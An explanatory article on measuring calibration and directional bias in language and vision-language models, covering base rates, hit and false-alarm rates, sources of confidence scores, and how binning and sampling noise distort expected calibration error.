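# Calibration of Stated Confidence and Directional Bias in Language and Vision Models

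## Confidence, accuracy, base rate and direction

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Meteorologists developed the idea for weather forecasts, and researchers now apply it to language models, which take in and produce text, and to vision-language models, which also take in images. A user can ask either kind of model for an answer and a percentage for how sure it is. Directional bias is a tendency to give one answer, such as "yes" or "up", more often than the evidence warrants. People confuse the two because a model that habitually gives one answer can look both accurate and well calibrated when that answer is correct for most of the questions.

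Suppose a vision-language model receives 1,000 charts of past share prices and has to predict whether each price will be higher a month later. It answers "up, 70% sure" for every chart. Prices rise in 700 cases, so the model is right 70% of the time, which exactly matches its stated confidence. These results alone don't show whether the model can read a chart, or whether it knows the limits of its own knowledge.

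### Four numbers that can coincide

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The base rate is the share of test cases in which the event, here a price rise, happens. For yes-or-no questions, it is the share whose correct answer is Yes. The base rate depends only on the test set, not on the model. Stated confidence is the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. Event probability is the probability it gives that a named event happens, whichever answer it chooses.

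In the chart case, all four quantities equal 70%, which makes the case hard to interpret. If the same model is run on a month in which only 400 of 1,000 prices rise, the base rate and the accuracy both drop to 40%, while the stated confidence and the event probability stay at 70%.

Stated confidence and event probability convert into each other when there are exactly two outcomes. Write c for the stated confidence:

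- if the answer is "up", the probability of a rise is c;
- if the answer is "down", the probability of a rise is 1 − c.

"Down, 80% sure" means a 20% probability of a rise only if "down" covers every other outcome, including an unchanged price. If the test also allows "flat" as an answer, the remaining 20% is shared between "flat" and "up" in unknown proportions. An answer such as "up, 40% sure" is a warning sign because it implies a 60% probability of no rise, which conflicts with the choice of "up".

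One way to avoid these difficulties is to ask for each quantity separately. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, Wang (2026) tested models on candlestick charts, which show each period's opening, closing, highest and lowest prices as a bar with thin lines at its ends. Wang asked the models for a direction (which could be "uncertain"), a probability of a rise and a confidence. The scoring program excludes any response whose direction or probability is ambiguous.

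The conversion matters because comparing stated confidence with accuracy reveals overconfidence, while comparing event probability with the base rate reveals a lean towards one outcome. Suppose 500 of 1,000 prices rise. A model answers "up, 80% sure" on half the charts and "down, 80% sure" on the other half, and gets 600 right. Its mean stated confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Its mean event probability is the average of 80% and 20%, or 50%, which equals the base rate, so it has no lean towards rises or falls.

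### The two-by-two table

When a forecast is a plain yes or no, every case falls into one of four cells. *Forecast verification*, a reference site written by meteorologists, illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | It rained | It did not rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "rain"** | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| **Forecast "no rain"** | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
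| **Total** | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Accuracy is (82 + 222) / 365, or 83%. The base rate of rain is 105 / 365, or 29%. A forecaster who answered "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%, so most of the 83% accuracy can be achieved without any forecasting skill.

Each column of the table gives one more rate. The hit rate is the share of true cases answered Yes, here 82 of the 105 wet days, or 78%. The false-alarm rate is the share of false cases answered Yes, here 38 of the 260 dry days, or 15%. The gap between the two rates reflects the forecaster's ability to tell wet days from dry ones, because a forecaster who ignored the sky would forecast rain about as often before dry days as before wet ones. If both rates are high, the forecaster answers Yes often. The chart model from the opening always answered Yes, with 700 hits and 300 false alarms, so both of its rates are 100%.

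The false-alarm rate is easily confused with other fractions that have similar names and the same numerator. Dividing the 38 false alarms by the 120 forecasts of rain gives the false alarm *ratio*, 32%, which is the proportion of rain forecasts that failed. Some authors divide by all the cases, as Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do in the "FP Rate" column of *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*. In a fair real-life counterpart to the opening case, they gave seven commercial vision-language models daily and weekly candlestick charts of the same share, asked for its return over the next 30 trading days, and counted a positive number as a predicted rise. On shares from a large Chinese index, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 623 hits, 648 false alarms, 1,670 misses and 1,834 correct negatives. Its "FP Rate" is 648 / 4,775, or 13.6%. Its false-alarm rate, which counts only the cases in which the share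 did not rise, is 648 / 2,482, or 26.1%.

Compared with a hit rate of 27.2% (623 of 2,293 rises), a figure of 13.6% would suggest that the model was twice as likely to predict a rise when one was coming. With the right denominator, the two rates are almost equal. The model predicted a rise on about one chart in four, whether or not the price then rose. Its accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 52.0% for always answering "down".

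Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same accuracy on the same charts, 51.2%, but almost no directional bias. It predicted a rise on 2,240 charts, close to the 2,293 that rose. Its hit rate was 48.0% and its false-alarm rate was 45.9%, so it barely distinguished rises from falls. Hu and colleagues measure directional bias by taking the share of predicted rises minus the share of predicted falls, then subtracting the same difference for the real outcomes. Claude Haiku scores about −0.43, which they grade as strongly biased, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores about −0.02, which they grade as "well-calibrated". That label is unfortunate because the formula doesn't use stated probabilities, and random guessing with even odds would earn the same grade on a balanced test.

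### Three separate questions

There are three things to ask of a model that gives answers with probabilities attached.

- Do the probabilities match the frequencies? This is calibration.
- Does the model tell true cases from false ones? This is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out true.
- Does it lean one way? This is directional bias.

A model can do poorly on calibration, discrimination or directional balance while doing well on the other two. On a test with 500 rises and 500 falls, a model that gets 400 of each right but reports 99% confidence in every answer discriminates well and favors neither direction, but it is badly overconfident because only 80% of its answers are correct. A model that flips a coin for each chart and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and favors neither direction, but it cannot tell a rise from a fall.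 A model whose probabilities of a rise are accurate and well spread out can still predict far more rises than occur if it answers "up" whenever that probability exceeds 30%.

Some real models behave much like the coin-flipper. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) demonstrates this with four language models.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a large gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy, typically between 0.16 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction that mapped each confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level shrank the gap to between 0.005 and 0.032. But the correction relabels the confidence levels without reordering them, so it did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer still had higher confidence than a randomly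 chosen wrong one only 53% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

### Where the methods came from

These problems predate language models. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the systematic study of forecast quality to the dispute that followed, and several of the scores proposed then are still in use.

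Later, Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with what happened. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster gave rain a chance below 20%, and 50% of the time when the forecaster gave it 80% or more. The forecaster could clearly tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but the stated probabilities needed adjusting.

Psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli give rise to perception, provided a way to separate ability from bias toward one answer. An observer who reports a faint light on nearly every trial will catch nearly all the real ones, so a high detection rate alone is weak evidence of good eyesight. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separately estimates how well the observer can tell whether the light is present and how readily the observer answers "yes". Landy, in *Signal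 Detection Theory*, notes that the same analysis is now applied to baggage screeners and to diagnosis from medical images.

Economists faced this problem when judging market timers, investors who try to predict when shares will beat safe assets. In *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, Henriksson and Merton (1981) compare a forecaster who always predicts that shares will win to a stopped clock. In a rising market that forecaster is right more than half the time, but the forecasts are worthless. Their test measures how often a forecaster is right when shares win and, separately, when they lose. If the two proportions add up to one, the forecasts have no value. This is the same condition as a hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate, the comparison made with the two columns of the rain table.

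### Acting on a confidence number

Users cannot rely on a model's general reputation for accuracy to judge how far to trust a particular confidence percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading language models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Suppose a contract costs 75 and pays 100 if a price rises, and a user buys it whenever a model puts the probability of a rise at 80%. If the model is calibrated, prices rise in 80% of these cases and the user gains 5 per contract on average. If prices rise in only 60% of them, the model is overconfident and the user loses 15 per contract on average.

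Many applications accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. This works only if the model has good discrimination, meaning that its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with a reward for accurate confidence and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A threshold set on the easier problems would therefore accept many wrong answers to the harder ones.

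The lean determines which kind of mistake the user will mostly face, and the two kinds are seldom equally harmful. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means a second look at a suitcase, while a miss may put a bomb on a plane, so a lean towards "yes" is sensible. *Forecast verification* likewise accepts that forecasters may have good reason to predict fog at airports too often. But the right lean depends on how much harm each mistake would do to the user, which is information the model may not have. A user who has trustworthy event probabilities can set the threshold accordingly, but one who sees only "up" or "down" has to accept the model's threshold.

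## Which number counts as the model's confidence

To check whether "80% sure" means right 80% of the time, researchers first have to decide where the 80% comes from. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". The model might write that it is 95% sure. The software running it might record that "Canberra" had a 62% probability of coming next. If the person repeats the question ten times, the model might answer "Canberra" seven times. In conversation, it might say only that the capital is "probably" Canberra. Researchers use all four as measures of confidence, but they are probabilities of different events, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

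| Source | What it requires | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | Only the model's text | That the answer is correct, as stated by the model |
| Token probability | Access to the model's output probabilities | That the model continues the preceding text with exactly these words |
| Agreement between samples | Repeated calls and a rule for matching answers | That another run gives the same answer |
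| Words such as "probably" | A scale that turns words into numbers | Whatever the scale's makers measured |

### The four sources, step by step

A model's stated confidence is the percentage it writes, which a user can get just by asking in the prompt. But the model generates this number like any other text, so it need not track correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested what it does track. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

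Kumaran measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. For four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence on a ten-step scale had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. In every test, it predicted the model's later choice to give or withhold the answer better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. That could happen because the models withheld answers whenever their confidence was low, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly measure how firmly the model will stand by its answer.

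At each step of writing, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, that letter's probability can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71, nearly double the product.

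Neither figure is a probability of being correct. If a model could equally well write "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", the probability is split between the two wordings. If the model reasons before answering, the formula gives the probability of the answer conditional on that reasoning. After an argument that ends "so it must be B", the letter B will be nearly certain even if the argument was wrong. One remedy is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

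*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) notes that closed models often return token probabilities, but Kumaran points out that the written rating is the only measure available for many widely deployed models.

Measuring agreement between samples doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it takes several calls per question. The software has to choose tokens with some randomness, or every run would give the same reply. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) explains that token probabilities approximate how often each answer would appear over many identical queries, so for one-token answers the two methods are close. A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

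In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from a small model, Gemma 3 4B. All ten were correct on 963 questions, none were on 729, and some were on the other 308. The number of correct samples separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. However, counting correct samples requires an answer key, which a user doesn't have. A user could instead check whether the ten answers agree. Disagreement would be a useful warning on the 729 questions the model always got wrong, but if it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, it would look completely confident.

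Confidence expressed in words must be converted to numbers, and one way is to use the numbers people assign to those words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 phrases, from "impossible" at 0 through "tossup" at 0.50 to "definite" at 0.99. When they applied this scale to GPT-4o's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, it ranked right and wrong answers worse than chance. They then fitted a separate scale to each model, giving each phrase the value that best predicted whether answers containing it were correct. This value estimates the model's accuracy when it uses the phrase. Fitting the scale requires questions with known answers, and the scale may not hold for other kinds of question.

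Models also interpret these words differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" about 51% on average, compared with 37% in human studies. Researchers can avoid some of the ambiguity by giving the model a list of expressions with fixed ranges. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used ten classes, in which "Likely" means 60% to 70% and "Almost certain" means 90% to 100%.

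### One answer scored in three contexts

Studies that compare written and token confidence have reached opposite conclusions about which is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the measurement procedure can decide the result. They ran five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model received a prompt asking for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then froze the answer, the written probability and the verdict on whether the answer was right. Only the text in front of the answer changed when they read its token probability:

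- in the bare context, the user's turn held the question and the word "Answer:", and the model's reply began with the answer;
- in the second context, "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply;
- in the third, the original prompt came first and the reply began with "Guess:", as it had when the model produced the answer.

They scored calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for which lower is better. These are the averages over the 20 settings:

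| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The three ECE figures for token probability are almost the same only because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the bare context, the ECEs of the written score and the token score differed by 0.304 on average within a setting. Moving to the original prompt shifted that difference by 0.287, and in 8 of the 20 settings it reversed which score was better calibrated.

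Whether the bare context or the original prompt gives the smaller error depends on how hard the questions are. The mean token score was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 under the original prompt. If a model is right 70% of the time, the bare-context mean is 55 points too low, while the original-prompt mean is only 3 points too high. If it is right 30% of the time, the bare context gives the smaller error, 15 points compared with 43.

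AUROC avoids this dependence on accuracy because it uses only the order of the scores, but it also changed. Written confidence ranked answers better than token probability did in the bare context, and worse under the original prompt. Most of the improvement in ranking came from adding an instruction to give a short answer, and asking for a probability made almost no difference. The instruction plausibly helped because a chat model given a bare question tends to start a full sentence, so it gives a short answer a low probability even when that answer is right.

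The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker when the models chose among lettered options. ECE shifted by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and which kind of confidence had the better AUROC never changed. For free-text answers, a claim that one kind of confidence is better than the other means little without the full prompt.

Even with lettered options, the probability can be read in two ways. Suppose A has a probability of 0.30, the other three letters share 0.20, and the remaining 0.50 belongs to words such as "The". The raw confidence in A is 30%, but as a share of the probability given to valid letters it is 60%. Calibration error computed from either number is commonly called ECE. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) computed ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two versions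 differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 with a single rule for identifying the model's answer.

### Replies without a usable number

Karmakar and Chatterjee's main results come from five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their written confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same questions. Every model was still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, although Llama-3.2-3B's overconfidence fell from 60 points to 32. These were small models answering hard questions, and on four easier datasets written confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability.

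Those averages include only the prompts for which at least 80% of the replies contained a number that the scoring program could extract. Some prompts fell far short. Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for 0.2% of the examples with one wording of a sentiment-classification task, and for 98.8% with another. Only the wording of the task differed, not the request for the confidence that followed it. A success rate averaged over prompts would have hidden the near-total failure of the first wording.

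Researchers usually drop replies that contain no readable confidence number, which can bias the calibration estimate unless those replies resemble the rest. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 800 replies contain a readable number. Among those 800, mean confidence is 90% and accuracy is 85%, so the model looks overconfident by 5 points. If it got 60 of the other 200 right, its accuracy on the whole test is 74%. If its mean confidence on those 200 was also 90%, it is actually overconfident by 16 points. Setting the missing confidence values all to 0% and then all to 100% bounds mean confidence between 72% and 92%, so the model could be anywhere from 2 points underconfident to 18 points overconfident.

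There is evidence that replies missing a confidence number are often wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and had a separate model judge how much doubt each reply expressed. Smaller models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of doubt. The judge rated many of these replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the small models appeared to be good at flagging their own errors. Excluding badly formatted replies would instead remove many errors from the test.

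Dropping unreadable replies can also distort a comparison between models. Cacioli trained two versions of the same model, one on randomly shuffled confidence targets as a control. On a multiple-choice test, 470 of 498 replies from the properly trained version were readable, compared with 66 from the control. Cacioli therefore warns that the comparison is not fully controlled.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

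A useful confidence score should change when the answer changes, but not when only the wording does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. They reworded the instruction in ten ways, but not the question, and measured how much the confidence varied when the answer kept its meaning. They also sampled ten answers to each question under a single prompt to compare confidence between answers that meant the same thing and answers that did not.

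Written confidence barely changed in any of these tests. On a set of science questions, it scored 0.99 out of 1 for robustness to reworded instructions and 1.00 for stability across equivalent answers, but only 0.03 for sensitivity to a change in meaning. A model that wrote "95%" every time would score 1 on the first two measures and 0 on the third. Token probability was somewhat more responsive, scoring 0.17 for sensitivity and 0.94 for robustness.

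Sensitivity can mislead because it increases with any change in confidence, including one in the wrong direction. In the paper's simulation, a score that was random for each answer reached a sensitivity of 0.18. However, its stability was only 0.72, compared with 0.92 for token probability on the science questions.

The robustness of token probability here does not contradict Kim and Kang, because Xia and colleagues asked for a short answer in all ten of their instructions. Removing that request has a large effect, even though rewording it has little.

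To measure sensitivity, Kim and Kang instead inserted an answer of their choice into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. Models gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22% of pairs and gave both answers the same confidence in 46%. Wording had a larger effect on trivia questions, where replacing one correct name for the answer with another, usually closer to the models' own phrasing, raised confidence by 11.4 points.

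### Clumping near the top of the scale

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole numbers, but models use few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used between 15 and 28 different values on three datasets, and that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it reported for 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those. Cacioli's small model was more extreme, giving the maximum value in 97.7% of its reports.

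When stated confidences clump at a few values, a small change in the threshold for accepting answers can have a large effect. Raising the threshold from 95 to 96, for example, would reject another 42% of GPT-5.2's answers. Clumping also leaves too few answers across most of the scale to show whether a stated confidence of 40% or 60% is informative.

Changing the scale helps only a little. Dai and Wang asked for confidence between 0 and 73, and GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading out. A scale from 0 to 20 did better than the standard one for every model. On a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Some of this gain may come from the measure itself, which splits reports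 at 90% and 95% of the scale, where the reports cluster.

### Making a confidence figure reproducible

Another researcher can reproduce a confidence figure only if its authors state how they obtained it. Kim and Kang and Karmakar and Chatterjee both provide checklists. Together with the problems above, they call for the following:

- The source of the number, and the exact prompts for the answer and the confidence, including the scale and the order of instruction and question.
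- For token probabilities, all the text before the scored answer, the method of combining tokens, and whether the figure is raw or a share of the valid options.
- For repeated samples, their number, the randomness setting and the rule for deciding that two answers match.
- For words, the full scale and its origin, or the judge model and its prompt.
- The share of replies with a readable confidence, separately for each model, dataset and prompt, and the treatment of the rest.
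- The distribution of the reported values, since a mean of 90% could come from one value or from many.
- The rule that marks an answer as correct.

How answers are scored can matter as much as the confidence itself. Karmakar and Chatterjee originally marked a reply correct if the correct letter appeared at the start of the reply or of its last line. When models reasoned before answering a set of science questions, this rule gave accuracies of 10% to 20%. A rule that searched the same replies for the chosen letter gave 47% to 71%, a large enough difference to change a model's measured overconfidence from severe to moderate.

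Published work often omits details of how a confidence score was obtained. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 studies, covering 15 methods, that compare written confidence with a probability-based score. For four methods, the studies did not fully state the context in which they obtained the score, and for eight they linked no code.

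## Comparing stated confidence with accuracy, bin by bin

Once researchers have settled where a confidence number comes from, they can compare it with how often the model is right. Write C for the stated confidence and Z for the result, with Z = 1 for a right answer and Z = 0 for a wrong one. The model is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

for every confidence c that it uses. Answers given at 80%, for example, are right exactly 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues use this definition for the stated confidence of language models. For an event probability, Z = 1 means that the event happened, and the arithmetic is the same.

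Calibration requires stated confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level separately. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to half of its answers and 80% to the other half, and 70% of the answers in each half are correct. Its mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 70%, but it isn't calibrated at either level.

The definition also refers to the model's true accuracy at each confidence level, which a finite test can only estimate. Most difficulties in measuring calibration come from having to estimate it.

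### A reliability diagram by hand

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only three confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 204 | 68% | 12 points |
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. Here the points are (60, 55), (80, 68) and (95, 80), all below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at every level. If a model states many confidence values, researchers group neighboring ones into bins and plot each bin's mean confidence against its accuracy.

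Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.131

The root-mean-square version squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

√(0.1 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.12² + 0.6 × 0.15²) = √0.01807 ≈ 0.134

The signed gap is mean confidence minus overall accuracy. Mean confidence is 0.1 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.6 × 95% = 87%. The model got 739 of 1,000 answers right, or 73.9%, so the signed gap is 13.1 points.

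The signed gap equals the ECE here because all three gaps have the same sign. If 75 of the 100 answers at 60% were right, the model would be underconfident by 15 points in that bin. The ECE would rise to 0.141, while the signed gap would fall to 11.1 points because the underconfidence would cancel part of the overconfidence in the other bins.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the signed gap, and the ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors. Neither does the root-mean-square version, which gives more weight to large gaps. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer this version because extremely poor calibration tends to do more harm. None of the three numbers shows which confidence levels are poorly calibrated.

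The name "ECE" can also mislead, because papers define it differently. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, use it for the mean squared gap without the final square root. By that definition, the same model in the example scores 0.018 instead of 0.131.

Cancellation occurs in real results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the signed gap alongside the ECE because the ECE doesn't reveal direction. In its LifeEval test, a model guesses a person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is correct to within a certain number of years. The reasoning model GPT-o3 had a mean confidence of 54.1% and a mean score of 54.2%, so its signed gap was almost zero, but its ECE was 0.029. Luck in the outcomes cannot explain the nonzero ECE, because LifeEval scores each guess by the probability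 given by US life tables. GPT-o3 was too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others.

### Calibration error from noise alone

A perfectly calibrated model will rarely get an ECE of zero. Suppose it states 80% confidence in each of 20 answers. On average 16 will be right, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual, and either would appear as a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

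The expected size of this gap follows from two facts. The accuracy observed on n answers, each with probability p of being right, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). A quantity that varies around zero in a bell curve has an average absolute size of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected absolute gap is therefore approximately

√(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 20, this is 0.80 × 0.089, or about 0.07. It shrinks slowly as the bin fills:

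| Answers in the bin | Expected gap for a calibrated model at 80% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 300 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 |

Averaging over bins doesn't remove sampling error, because the ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap first. Suppose a benchmark of 300 questions is split into 15 equal bins, with 20 answers in each. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is around 80% throughout would have an ECE of about 0.07. With five bins its ECE would be about 0.04, and with a single bin about 0.02. So on a benchmark of a few hundred questions, an ECE of 0.07 is weak evidence of miscalibration, and a difference between 0.06 and 0.08 is weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

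Noise distorts ECE less when the true gaps are large, because it then shrinks the measured gaps about as often as it enlarges them. In the three-level example, noise alone would give a calibrated model an ECE of about 0.014, far less than the observed 0.131. The distortion is greatest for the best-calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a million test sets of 200 answers each from a perfectly calibrated model, with confidence values patterned on those of an image classifier. With 15 equal-width bins, the measured ECE was consistently large, though the true error was zero. They suggest reading the E in ECE as "estimated" instead of "expected".

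This error can affect which method is chosen for recalibration, the adjustment of a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Roelofs and colleagues used the ECE to choose among three such methods for each of ten image classifiers. It selected the same method as their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three classifiers. An alternative measure they designed to reduce the bias agreed with that estimate for seven.

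### How binning changes the result

Using fewer bins reduces noise, but it can also hide real errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies both sampling error in each bin's averages and opposite gaps that cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin covering 90% to 100% holds 300 answers at 92% confidence, of which 98% are right, and 300 at 98% confidence, of which 92% are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is off by 6 points in each group.

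Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also show that for any set of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a recalibrated image classifier tested on 25,000 images, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. An ECE can therefore be too high because of noise or too low because of cancellation. On a small benchmark, noise is the more likely problem.

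The placement of the bins also matters. Equal-width bins divide the scale into intervals such as 0–10% and 10–20%, whereas equal-count bins put the same number of answers in each. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates. Dai and Wang computed the ECE in several ways from the same answers and stated confidences on 1,000 multiple-choice questions:

| Bins | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
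|---|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| 10 of equal count | 0.051 | 0.078 |

GPT-5.2's highest ECE is twice its lowest. It has a lower error than Llama in every row, so any comparison that uses a single method would rank the two models the same way. But if one paper reported 0.082 for GPT-5.2 with equal-width bins and another reported 0.078 for Llama with equal-count bins, a reader would wrongly conclude that Llama was better calibrated.

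Clumping, where a model reuses a few confidence values, causes problems for both kinds of bin. It leaves most equal-width bins empty. With ten equal-count bins, each should hold 10% of the answers, but 42% of GPT-5.2's answers had the same confidence. The software then has to split identical confidences across several bins, perhaps by their order in the file, which adds noise.

When stated confidences cluster at a few values, it is better to use one bin per value. This follows the definition of calibration directly, and overconfidence at one value can't cancel underconfidence at another. But some values will have only a few answers. A researcher can merge those values with their neighbors, as long as the merging rule doesn't depend on which answers were right.

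Clumping can make calibration error easier to estimate. Chatterjee and Barber give a proof that if confidence can take any value in a range, no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible model, however many answers there are. The true accuracy could vary sharply between neighboring values, and almost no two answers would share a value. A model that uses only 20 values avoids this problem because a large enough test will contain many answers at each value.

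The boundaries between bins need care because models tend to state round numbers, which can fall exactly on a boundary. Michael and colleagues use ten equal-width bins and add an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 100%, so that claims of certainty don't mix with answers at 90% or 95%. But their formula puts an answer at exactly 90% in the bin below that boundary, while the labels on their diagrams put it in the bin above. For a model that states 90% most often, this discrepancy could change the bin for over a third of the answers.

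### Estimates that allow for noise

One remedy is to subtract the error that noise is expected to cause. Kumar and colleagues analyze a correction that meteorologists developed. For a bin with n answers and accuracy a, it subtracts a(1 − a)/(n − 1) from the squared gap. In the three-level example, the squared gap at 60% is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the correction is 0.55 × 0.45 / 99, which is also 0.0025, so that bin no longer contributes to the error. The other corrections are small, and the root-mean-square error falls from 0.134 to 0.132.

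The correction reduces the number of answers needed for a reliable estimate, especially when there are many bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that this number grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with it. The correction does not fix cancellation inside bins. It applies to squared gaps, and for the ordinary ECE Kumar and colleagues offer only a rule of thumb that worked well in their experiments.

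ECE-sweep, from Roelofs and colleagues, uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. The method assumes that a model's true accuracy doesn't fall as its confidence rises, so it treats any such fall as noise from bins that are too small. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models because ordinary ECE is so sensitive to the choice of bins.

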